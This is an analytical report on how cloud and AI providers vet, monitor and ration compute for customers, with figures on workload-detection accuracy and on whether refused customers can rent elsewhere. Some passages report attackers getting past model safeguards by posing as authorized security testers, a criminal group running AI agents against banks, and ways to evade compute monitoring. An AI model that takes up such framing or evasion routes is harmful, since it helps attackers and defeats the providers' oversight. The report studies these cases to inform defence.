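Customers who ask for a higher quota are more likely to have to explain the request, but the refusals they describe mostly concern money and account history. One customer, who wanted GPUs to stream 3D graphics to business clients, wrote on AWS's help forum that AWS had refused because the machines could run up large fees (*Problem launching instance of EC2 server for GPU intensive applications*). Google Cloud turned down another customer, SRR, whose account was five days old, for "insufficient service usage history".

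A long payment history doesn't always help a customer get GPUs. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, an independent contractor and longtime paying Google Cloud customer describes automatic refusals even for the cheapest GPU. Google's sales staff said they couldn't help because the project was personal and didn't belong to an organization.

These are a few complaints from frustrated customers, and at least one is several years old, but they fit the providers' published rules. AWS, for example, gives priority for higher Bedrock quotas to customers who already use up their current quota. A provider that worries about unpaid bills will be suspicious of a new account that wants GPUs, whether its owner is a student or a criminal. Neither the contractor nor the graphics customer mentions being asked about harm.

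### Signing a large contract

A customer that wants thousands of accelerators usually has to negotiate with the provider, which then checks the customer against sanctions lists and export rules. Shenzhen University's use of restricted Nvidia chips through AWS suggests that these checks can miss a customer's ties to a foreign government. No large cloud provider is publicly known to have refused an AI lab a contract because of what the lab's next model might be able to do.

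In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate, as Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported. Anthropic had already barred customers in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Chinese-owned companies may be forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services in China.

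An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a substantial loss when its sales were running at about $5 billion a year. The actual loss may have been smaller, because Anthropic had just introduced weekly usage limits for its subscribers, and other customers could probably use some of the freed capacity.

The rule covers only eligibility, so it doesn't give a company with a 40% Chinese shareholder lower priority for capacity. It also relies on customers to be honest about who they are. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models and had used those answers to train their own models.

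### What the usage policies cover

Once a customer has capacity, the provider's usage policy limits what the customer can do with it. AWS last changed its general policy in July 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The one-page policy prohibits six kinds of conduct: illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, promoting violence or other serious harm, child sexual abuse, attacks on computer systems, and spam. AWS may investigate any suspected violation and disable access to the content or resources involved. It may consider how well a customer polices its own users when deciding whether that customer has broken the policy.

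A second AWS policy from January 2025 forbids customers to use its AI services for intentional disinformation, unlawful tracking, getting around a model's safety filters, or letting a weapon kill without human control. Customers must also describe their intended uses if AWS asks. AWS could use this clause much like the one in the scheme described earlier.

The second policy applies to AI services that AWS provides, including other companies' models on Bedrock. A customer that rents plain EC2 machines and runs its own model on them seems to fall mainly under the 2021 policy. Using that model to hack a bank would clearly violate the policy. But if the customer was training a model that could help design a pathogen, and had not yet broken any law, AWS might struggle to show that it had violated any of the six rules.

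The AI labs name more of the worst dangers in their rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid using their models to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or to attack computer systems. Google and Microsoft also have separate rules for their AI services. Google forbids using generative AI to produce malware or help terrorists, for example. A customer who ignores any of these rules can continue until someone notices.

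### Models for vetted customers only

Providers sometimes check customers before allowing a dangerous use. In 2022, Microsoft began requiring customers to apply and state their purpose before using facial recognition on Azure. AI labs now also check customers who want to use models that can find and exploit software flaws.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, through a program called Project Glasswing. The organizations included government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic wanted them to fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. In June, it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic said a wider release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

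Anthropic released Fable 5, its first public Mythos-class model, on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). When someone asks Fable 5 for risky help with hacking or biology, it passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8 (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*). Security professionals who need more help can apply to be vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access for them, and OpenAI runs comparable programs.

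| Program | Who can apply | What the company checks | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Identity or business registration, and a description of the security work | Analyze malware, confirm flaws, respond to attacks |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, with up to 75 users each | Also evidence of professional testing, and stricter security controls | Carry out authorized break-ins and write attack tools |
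| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems, with up to 25 users each | Also authority to test such systems, in a review with the US government | Test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak | Businesses and security practitioners | Extra identification and professional use | Use the most capable models for security work that could also help attackers |
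| OpenAI, life sciences | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety and security controls, among other things | Use less restricted versions for biology research |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but says Red Team decisions are taking longer because of high demand. A shortage of review capacity, not chips, causes this delay. To qualify for Red Team Access, small testing firms without an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide a recent report or client reference. Two skilled testers who founded their company this summer might therefore get only Defense Access.

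Anthropic also requires organizations to protect their own accounts, for instance by replacing their software's keys at least every seven days, which makes it harder for an attacker to take over a vetted customer's access. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. With some exceptions, it also requires participants to let it store their data so that it can look for misuse.

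These checks also depend on the cloud provider. On Bedrock, AWS sets the access criteria for each Claude model, and Anthropic's staff can't get into the machines that run it, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. Anthropic's program normally requires human review of automated safety warnings, which Bedrock doesn't yet allow, so for now only organizations with a special exemption can use the program there. A security firm that has passed Anthropic's vetting might therefore be unable to use the program on Bedrock, though it could use it through Azure or Claude Platform on AWS, which is separate from Bedrock.

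OpenAI's cybersecurity program is larger. In April 2026 the company said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI says it also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model made for this work, to government institutes in the US and Britain so that they could test its abilities and safeguards. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that identity checks won't prevent all misuse and describes them as an addition to its other safeguards.

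Biology programs are more selective. OpenAI limits its program to institutions it already has contracts with, and acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards get in the way of some useful research. In August, Anthropic said that Fable would keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic also said it had enrolled the first participants in a program to give life scientists access to Mythos. Biologists outside the program had to use the weaker Opus models.

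This gives the labs some of the power that worries critics of private vetting. Axios points out that the labs now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security company that Anthropic turns down may have to compete with one that has access to Mythos.

### Safety or a shortage of chips?

Anthropic says it limited Mythos only for safety. In May, Bloomberg's Dave Lee described skeptics who wondered whether the company couldn't have handled the demand (*Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, 2026). He noted that their suspicion had grown because Claude was unreliable at the time and outside analysis had suggested that Mythos might be less of an advance than Anthropic had claimed.

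The White House also raised capacity that spring, when it opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organizations, for a total of roughly 120. It cited both security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reported that officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors and would need time to add more. One source feared that new users would make it harder for the government to use Mythos, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*.

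Anthropic disagreed. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

The release of Fable supports Anthropic's account, at least from June onwards. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms for the latest version. If Anthropic were holding back Mythos to save chips, it would be unlikely to offer the same model to the general public. Mythos, the unblocked version, is still restricted, very likely because of what it can do. This doesn't settle why Mythos was restricted in April, since Anthropic could have added capacity in the two months between the releases.

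On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the US. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to the Free Press Journal. A company can only distinguish between customers using information it has already collected, and Anthropic had not asked most of its users for a passport. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, Fortune (2026) reported.

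### Who discovers the misuse

Outsiders found several of the best-known abuses of cloud services. In May 2025, Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August, the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft then ordered a second review, and in September it cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

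Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the Guardian and said its sources had information the company couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft relied on its own business records and didn't read the unit's data. It cut off particular services but kept other contracts with the Israeli military, so the decision concerned one use by an established customer.

In two cases in 2021, AWS also learned of abuse from outsiders. In August it took down an Islamic State propaganda site after the Washington Post found it on AWS's machines, according to ITPro's *AWS to expand Trust and Safety team amid fight against harmful content*. A month earlier it had closed accounts linked to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, after Amnesty International traced some of the company's attacks to Amazon's services. AWS said at the time that its safety team acts quickly once it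 is aware of abuse.

AI labs themselves find more of the problems they report, partly because they can examine what customers ask their models. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it believes to be backed by the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organizations, and it banned the accounts over the next ten days. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had tried to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to its February 2026 threat report. But the labs choose which cases to publish, and they can't report the ones they miss. Futurism reported that Anthropic investigated possible unauthorized access to Mythos only weeks after limiting the model to a small group.

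In each case, the company closed an account or withdrew a service after the customer had used it. None of these companies is publicly known to have given a suspicious customer lower priority or a smaller quota while it investigated.

### Whether vetted customers move up the queue

None of these companies publicly offers customers higher priority for passing a safety check. On Anthropic's two most expensive individual plans, Mythos and Fable share an allowance of up to half the weekly usage limit, so a security researcher who has passed the vetting can ask questions that are more dangerous but doesn't get a larger allowance. Faster answers from Mythos 5.2 cost twice the normal price.

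OpenAI also treats verification and customer limits separately. A verified organization may still need a higher usage or budget limit before it can use a model. Organizations that fail the check keep their existing access, and Anthropic lets rejected applicants keep using its ordinary models. Neither company moves customers down the queue for failing a check.

Grants come closer to safety-based allocation. Anthropic gives scientists up to $50,000 per project in credits for its models, after checking each application for biological risks. In August 2026 it also announced $35 million in credits for people who secure open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). OpenAI has committed $10 million to similar work. These grants resemble the subsidies for defenders that Sastry and colleagues proposed, but they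 are small compared with what Google pays SpaceX, which is about $35 million for little more than a day of computing power. Credits also cover usage without giving recipients priority when servers are busy.

Project Glasswing did prioritize some customers for safety reasons, giving defenders Mythos months before the public got Fable. But Anthropic was rationing the model's capabilities, and said it had enough chips to serve more people. Restricting capabilities makes sense for hacking, where a few answers can be enough to cause harm.

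Defenders may need far more capacity than attackers, because they have to check all their software while an attacker needs only one flaw. A hospital's security team that has passed Anthropic's vetting can use Mythos to search its software for flaws. When demand is high, its requests still compete with those of companies writing advertisements, unless the hospital has paid for reserved capacity.

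## What a provider can see, and how much capacity misuse needs

Many attackers need so little AI capacity that a shortage hardly affects them. An attacker can use an ordinary account to have a model find one flaw in a hospital's software, and the provider sees no unusual order. But training a frontier model, one about as capable as the best that exist, takes a huge block of accelerators that the customer has to request. A review before allocation can therefore only catch people whose plans need enough capacity to trigger it.

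### Training a model

The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100.

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

2.9 million ÷ 30,000 chips ≈ 96 days

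Heim and colleagues gave a higher estimate in 2024, around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies that each chip does only a little over half as much useful work. Newer chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations per second would reduce the number needed to 12,000 for the same 96 days. A threshold set in chips therefore goes out of date with each generation, while one set in operations lasts longer, though Heim and colleagues want regulators to keep reviewing it as training methods improve.

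Nobody could train a model of this size through the booking systems described earlier. Training would take almost four years on the 2,048 GPUs that AWS allows in Capacity Blocks. Google's largest GPU booking in calendar mode, 640 GPUs for 90 days, would supply 2% of the chip-hours needed. The customer therefore has to negotiate with one of the few companies that own enough linked machines. At $4 per chip-hour, rent alone for the full training run would cost about $280 million.

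Smaller training runs can also be dangerous, and they are much easier to arrange. A run of 10^23 operations, more than AlphaFold 2 needed, takes about 2,900 chip-days, or 45 days on 64 chips. A customer can book 64 chips without speaking to anyone. The run would fall well below the lower threshold of 200 accelerators or 400,000 GPU-hours suggested earlier for a voluntary scheme.

Someone who wanted to fine-tune an existing model could start with one rented GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, fine-tuned 17 open-weight models on a single Nvidia H200. The largest had 21 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers recorded power use for only five seconds at a time, so their work doesn't show how long a useful change to a model would take.

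### Misuse through ordinary accounts

In October 2026, The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* reported that a criminal group, CyberCartel, had used AI agents to attack more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*, the group has existed since at least 2012 and can now attack more businesses, and do so faster, than it could by hand.

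Straiker, a security startup, reported the findings in *CARLIY0S*, named after the group's attack system. The group used Claude in four roles to assess possible attacks and debate which targets to choose, with an arbiter making the final decision. Five "Grok miners" collected 4,493 records, including passwords and financial account details. Straiker sells protection against AI attacks, so it benefits from publicizing alarming cases, but it had access to the group's own files.

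CyberCartel didn't need a block of accelerators for this, because it used commercial models and shared inference capacity with other customers. It also didn't need the most restricted models. The Claude models in Straiker's account are Sonnet and Opus, which Anthropic sells to the public. The Information's *How Bank Hackers Got Claude to Do Their Dirty Work* recalls that when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, security professionals warned that hackers would soon use similar models.

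Other incidents from 2026 look similar. *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes a WIRED story, covers attacks between May and August. One group targeted health care in Argentina and compromised at least 15 organizations. Two others showed less technical skill but still broke into several targets. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes prompts that Cisco's security researchers collected from attackers' computers. The attackers used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which ordinary programmers also use.

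Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a wider range of harms that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. One group ran a network of fake dating apps. In another case, according to Otto's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026), Chinese undergraduates produced tools for exploiting software flaws. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, whose abilities somebody was copying by collecting its answers. Fable was available to the public for only about two of the nine months, which partly explains why there was only one. Still, people used weaker models for all the other misuse Anthropic describes.

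Suppose, for illustration, that a hacking campaign's agents process 20 million tokens for each of 400 targets, at $2 per million tokens. The campaign would use 8 billion tokens and cost $16,000. OpenAI allows customers a million tokens per minute on Astra after $5 of purchases, and at that rate the work would take about five and a half days. However, those customers can spend only $500 a month, far less than the campaign would cost. The limit rises to $200,000 for customers who have bought $500 of credit. Low limits on new accounts could therefore delay a large campaign, though not for long.

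Someone who wants dangerous advice about biology would need far less capacity. A hundred answers of 1,000 tokens each total 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the same new customer's one-minute allowance.

The table gives rough amounts for each kind of harm.

| Harm | Capacity needed | Does the provider get a large order to review? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a dangerous frontier model | Tens of thousands of accelerators for months | Yes |
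| Training a specialized model, for example in biology | Dozens or hundreds of accelerators for weeks | Sometimes |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model for harm | One accelerator or more | Rarely |
| Automated hacking | Model accounts with fairly high limits, or a few machines running an open-weight model | Rarely |
| Fraud | Ordinary model accounts | Rarely |
| Dangerous questions about biology | A few answers from a capable model | No |

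Large blocks of accelerators are the scarcest capacity, and only the misuse in the first row clearly needs them. The shortage could also slow some of the work in the second and fourth rows. For the rest, an attacker needs so little capacity that they could usually get it by waiting for a quieter hour.

### What a provider sees when it rents out machines

When a customer rents machines, the provider knows who pays, where the customer logs in from, which machines the customer has and for how long. It measures how much data enters and leaves the cluster, and it can measure power use and traffic between machines. With standard tools it can see how busy each chip and its memory are. Heim and colleagues interviewed people at six providers in late 2023 and early 2024 and learned that providers often already collected such measurements to make their services run better.

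The provider doesn't normally look at the customer's code, data or model. Its terms usually forbid this unless the customer agrees, the provider has to fix a problem or the law requires it. A hospital with patient records in the cloud depends on that promise, and so does an AI lab whose model is worth billions of dollars. A provider that started reading everything to look for misuse would probably lose many honest customers.

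A provider knows how many machines a customer has because it assigned them itself. It can be less sure who the customer is, because a customer can give a false name or use someone else's payment card.

Heim and colleagues describe three checks a provider could run with this information. The simplest is identity verification, which confirms that customers are who they claim to be. For the few customers who want enough machines to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers copy the checks banks run on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. That would be reasonable for a $280 million order but not for a student renting one GPU.

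Workload classification means working out what type of job a customer is running, such as training or inference. The crudest way is to look at the order, since a customer who rents tens of thousands of accelerators with very fast connections between them is probably training a large model. The machines' activity is better evidence. During a big training run, the chips stay about equally busy, exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little to the internet. Machines running inference for a popular chatbot receive requests from outside all day, and their load changes with the number of users.

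To use these differences, the provider would first record known jobs on its own machines and build a classifier from the results. It would then ask customers with large clusters what they planned to run and compare their answers with the measurements. An employee would look into unclear cases.

Compute accounting measures how much computing power a customer has used. The provider can estimate this from the bill, as in the 10^26 calculation, or from the chips' counts of the instructions they have executed. The bill gives only an upper limit, because the customer could have left half the machines idle. It also doesn't show whether a customer that paid for 2.9 million chip-days trained one frontier model, trained 100 smaller ones or ran a chatbot. Workload classification can narrow down the possibilities by showing how much of the time went to training.

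Government inspectors who don't trust the company that runs the machines would need more secure measurements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes building meters into the chips, ideally in a protected area. A cloud provider checking its own customers needs this less, because it controls the machines.

### How accurate workload classification is

Early results were promising. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubted it would do as well in a commercial data center, where customers use many kinds of software and hardware. They also wrote that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

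Accuracy has improved since then. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier that uses nine measurements Nvidia's GPUs report about themselves, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, with readings taken once a second. The classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a GPU was training a model. It missed about 1% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work.

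At that rate, a provider with 1,000 large jobs that weren't training would get about 31 false alarms. It could set the classifier to flag fewer jobs, but it would then miss more training jobs. Accuracy fell when Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on a type of GPU that was missing from its training data, though it generally stayed above 90% between data center GPU models. A provider would want to add examples from each new chip it bought to the training data.

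Gargiulo and Kulp measured the electric current instead, with a probe around the power cables of their H200. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Their probe doesn't rely on software that the machine's operator could alter, which would be useful to an auditor checking the cloud provider itself. But they tested only one GPU, and fitting probes to every chip in a data center would take a lot of work.

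A meter for a whole building would be easier to install. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating together and exchanging results about once a second, and power use rises and falls with each cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and found that a meter taking at least two readings a second could detect at least 96% of the training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They had no recordings from a real data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off false alarms.

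Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current a GPU drew during the work its operator had declared, then looked for anything that didn't match, rather than teaching a classifier to recognize training. On a test day, the method detected all 188 periods of undeclared training, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

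A provider could use something similar to enforce a contract with a company that said it would run a chatbot. But if the rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours held for each of 1,000 GPUs, a provider watching them separately would get more than 100 false alarms an hour. It would probably have to ignore alarms from single chips and wait for many in the same cluster. Kimpson tested the method on one GPU with a small model, and it works only if the original recordings are complete and accurate.

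Some customers will try to stay below a threshold or disguise their work, and detection is less reliable against some of these attempts.

Even a perfect classifier would show the provider only whether a chip is training a model, not what the model is for. It would give the same result for an insurer's chatbot and for a model designed to help make a pathogen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may also become harder to distinguish as the two kinds of work become more alike.

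A possible way around this is confidential computing, which uses a protected part of the chip to let customers prove something about a job without revealing their code. A lab might prove that it had run a particular safety test on its model, for example. When Heim and colleagues wrote about these methods in 2024, nobody had fully tested them in commercial use. They also require the customer's cooperation, so they would be more useful for helping an honest lab show that it had kept its promises than for helping a provider find a criminal.

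### What a provider sees when it runs the model

A provider that runs a model as a service can examine prompts and answers, which are much better evidence of what a customer is doing than power use. If someone asks how to get into a bank's payment system, the provider can read the request and look at what the same account asked earlier. Systems that check the text can also block an answer before the customer receives it, whereas a company that only rents out machines may never learn that anyone asked.

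Reading the text doesn't always reveal the customer's intent. Bot Mutiny reports that all four groups in the CrowdStrike investigation got around the models' safeguards, often by presenting their work as authorized security testing. Real security testers make many of the same requests. To tell them from attackers, a lab may need to know who the customer is and whether the target's owner has agreed to the test. The vetting programs for security professionals collect some of this information, so they both control access and make monitoring more accurate.

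A lab also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. Straiker could study how CyberCartel combined Claude, Grok and Moonshot's Kimi because it had the group's files. Anthropic would have seen only the requests to Claude, and SpaceX only those to Grok, and each set of requests may have looked less suspicious than the whole operation. Labs can reduce this problem by telling each other about attackers, and Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

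Which company can monitor a request depends on how the customer reaches the model. Anthropic can check requests that a bank's customer service software sends to it directly, but if the software uses Claude through Bedrock, AWS has to do more of the checking. Either company might see only the bank's account, while the bank can tell which of its users is causing trouble.

Monitoring text intrudes on users' privacy. People ask models about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' secrets, and most of those who ask about viruses have an ordinary reason, such as a cold or an exam. Automated systems can check requests without an employee reading them, but a person usually has to review the serious cases before the company closes an account or calls the police.

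### False alarms in large and small groups

A check is less useful when honest customers greatly outnumber misusers. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 50 are misusing its services, and a check catches 80% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 40 misusers and about 1,000 honest customers, so only about one in 26 flagged customers is a misuser.

Now suppose the provider uses the same check on 500 requests for large blocks of capacity, five of them from misusers. It flags four of the misusers and about five honest customers. All these inputs are illustrative.

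| | All customers | Large requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 100,000 | 500 |
| Misusers among them | 50 | 5 |
| Misusers flagged | 40 | 4 |
| Honest customers flagged | About 1,000 | About 5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 4% | About 44% |

If each flag takes an employee four hours to investigate, the large requests take 36 hours in total. The provider could instead spend a week on each one, checking the owners and talking to the engineers. Investigating the 1,040 flags among all customers would take about 4,160 hours, or a year's work for two employees, and most of that time would be spent investigating customers who had done nothing wrong.

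Screening works better on the large requests partly because the example assumes that 1% of them come from misusers, compared with 0.05% of customers overall. Nobody has published the real rates. If large customers were no more likely to misuse capacity than anyone else, 500 requests would include an average of 0.25 from misusers. In most batches of 500, the provider would flag about five honest companies and find no misusers. It might still consider this worthwhile, because one misuser with 30,000 accelerators could do far more damage than one with a $5 account, and investigating five companies is cheap.

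Checking all 100,000 customers can also work if the provider does it in stages. Suppose an employee reads the suspicious requests from each of the 1,040 flagged accounts, confirms 90% of the misusers and wrongly suspects 5% of the honest customers. That leaves 36 misusers and about 50 honest customers, few enough for a careful investigation. A model service can do this because it has the text of the requests. A company that rents out machines can only look at more billing records and power measurements, which can't show whether a customer's model is writing advertisements or scams.

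Review before allocation therefore suits large requests, which come from few customers and involve a lot of capacity. Most small-scale misuse becomes visible only when someone uses the model, so whoever runs the model has to monitor its use. A cloud provider can both review and monitor customers of its own model service. When an AI lab rents chips from the provider, the provider can review the lab before signing the contract and require the lab to monitor its own users.

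Attackers who run a model themselves are the hardest cases. The groups that CrowdStrike investigated used DeepSeek's open-weight models as well as Claude. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a few rented machines, no lab sees the prompts, and the attacker looks to the cloud provider like a small customer running inference.

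## Whether a refused customer can go elsewhere

If a cloud provider recognizes an attacker and refuses to rent it machines, the attacker can apply to another provider the same afternoon. Whether it succeeds depends on how many other providers have machines free and whether they would refuse it too.

### How separate refusals combine

Imagine that ten providers have capacity to sell and that each refuses a dangerous customer 90% of the time. If their decisions are independent, so that one provider's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance that all ten refuse is:

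0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

The customer finds a seller 65% of the time, although every provider checks customers fairly well. If a shortage leaves only two providers with capacity, the chance that both refuse is 0.9^2, or 81%, so the customer's chance of success falls to 19% without any provider checking more carefully.

Scarcity makes it harder for a refused customer to go elsewhere, but how much harder depends on the size of the order. Only a handful of companies could ever supply 30,000 linked accelerators, and a shortage may reduce that to one or two. Dozens can supply 16 accelerators, and they rarely all run out at once, even in a shortage. If 50 providers each independently refuse 90% of the time, all 50 refuse in only about 0.5% of cases.

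The most lenient provider also matters more than the average one. If nine providers refuse a dangerous customer 99% of the time and the tenth refuses 20% of the time, the average refusal rate is still about 91%. But all ten refuse only 18% of the time, about half as often as if each refused 90% of the time.

A refusal can delay a customer even if another provider eventually sells to it, and the delay could matter if the customer is in a hurry. If the customer applies to one provider at a time and each review takes five days, as is typical for Google's ordinary reservations, it needs seven applications, or five weeks, for a better than even chance of finding a seller.

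Independence is a strong assumption. Providers that use the same sanctions list will all catch a company on it and all miss one that isn't, and a good forgery may fool every provider. If all ten always got the same result, they would all refuse 90% of the time, just as often as a single provider would.

Sharing information would also link providers' decisions. Suppose the first of ten providers refuses a dangerous customer 90% of the time and, when it does, warns the other nine, who then check more carefully and each refuse 99% of the time. The chance that all ten refuse rises to 0.9 × 0.99^9, or about 82%.

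Honest customers also rely on being able to go elsewhere, so they lose something when providers warn each other about customers they have refused. Suppose each provider wrongly refuses 3% of honest customers, and that after a warning the other providers refuse those customers 90% of the time, because it is hard to clear one's name. The table compares the cases using only invented inputs.

| | Dangerous customer, all of ten refuse | Dangerous customer, both of two refuse | Honest customer, all of ten refuse | Honest customer, both of two refuse |
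|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 35% | 81% | Almost never | 0.09% |
| Warning after the first refusal | 82% | 89% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Identical checks | 90% | 90% | 3% | 3% |

Warnings therefore add most when there are many sellers. With only two sellers, they raise the joint refusal rate by eight percentage points, but the share of honest customers shut out of the market also rises, from about 1 in 1,000 to 27 in 1,000.

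American providers that warned each other directly about customers could face the legal trouble that comes with a shared blacklist. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two House members introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department instead, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The department could then notice when several providers had reported the same customer.

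### Renting restricted chips abroad

The best evidence on substitutes comes from Chinese companies. In 2022 the United States began restricting exports of top Nvidia chips to China, but for years it had no clear rule against Chinese companies renting the same chips in another country.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced one such arrangement. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, an American server maker partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions. Aivres sold 32 racks containing about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, for roughly $100 million. Indosat had already found a customer for them, INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that wanted to train models for finance and health research. INF Tech said it did no military work and followed US export rules.

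A month later the Financial Times reported a larger case. Datasection, a Japanese company that used to sell marketing services, had about 15,000 Blackwell chips, and Tencent, one of China's biggest technology companies, had gained access to a large share of them through an intermediary. The contracts were worth more than $1.2 billion. Neither newspaper suggested that renting the chips was illegal at the time.

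Both blocks are big enough for serious training. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, Datasection's 15,000 chips would take about 77 days to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. INF Tech's 2,300 would take around 500 days.

Renting abroad may be a major source of computing power for Chinese companies. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports suggesting that these companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100s, which would increase China's access to advanced computing power by about 60%.

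Others may not be able to do the same. INF Tech and Tencent are established companies that could sign long contracts under their own names, and the sellers wanted their business. They had to get around a ban on *buying* chips, whereas a customer refused as dangerous would have to satisfy or deceive the next provider, which a known weapons laboratory would find harder.

Black-market prices also suggest that renting abroad is an imperfect substitute. In November, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips was selling for $2.8 million on the black market, as Chinese buyers ran short of both rented capacity abroad and the weaker chips they may legally buy. Few would pay that much or take the legal risk if they could easily rent all they wanted.

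### Neoclouds, resellers and owned machines

Customers who want less capacity have more choice. Some neoclouds rent accelerators by the hour to anyone with a payment card, and online marketplaces do the same with machines that belong to many small owners. A neocloud that borrowed heavily to buy its chips needs to keep them rented, so it may be less willing than AWS to turn away a paying customer.

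Resellers, which rent capacity in bulk and rent it out in smaller amounts, make a refusal harder to enforce. The owner of the machines deals with the reseller and may never learn who uses them, so it could end up serving a customer it had refused. A contract can require the reseller to check its own customers, but the refusal then depends on how well the reseller does this.

A customer who needs access to a model rather than computing hardware can switch to another model service. CyberCartel, the group that attacked Latin American banks, ran its agents on models from three companies, so a ban by one of them would have left it with two.

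People who run an open-weight model on their own machine don't need a cloud provider. A desktop computer with a good graphics card can run the smaller models, but the largest need a server with several expensive accelerators. A desktop also handles far fewer requests than a rented cluster, so an attacker who wants hundreds of agents working at once will probably still want to rent.

The table gives rough judgments of what a single provider's refusal costs a customer during a shortage.

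| What the customer needs | Where else it can look | Likely cost of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A few answers from a capable model | Another lab's model, or an open-weight model | Hours, perhaps a worse answer |
| A few accelerators | Neoclouds, resellers, its own machine | Hours or days |
| Hundreds of accelerators | Neoclouds, resellers, bookable blocks | Weeks and a higher price |
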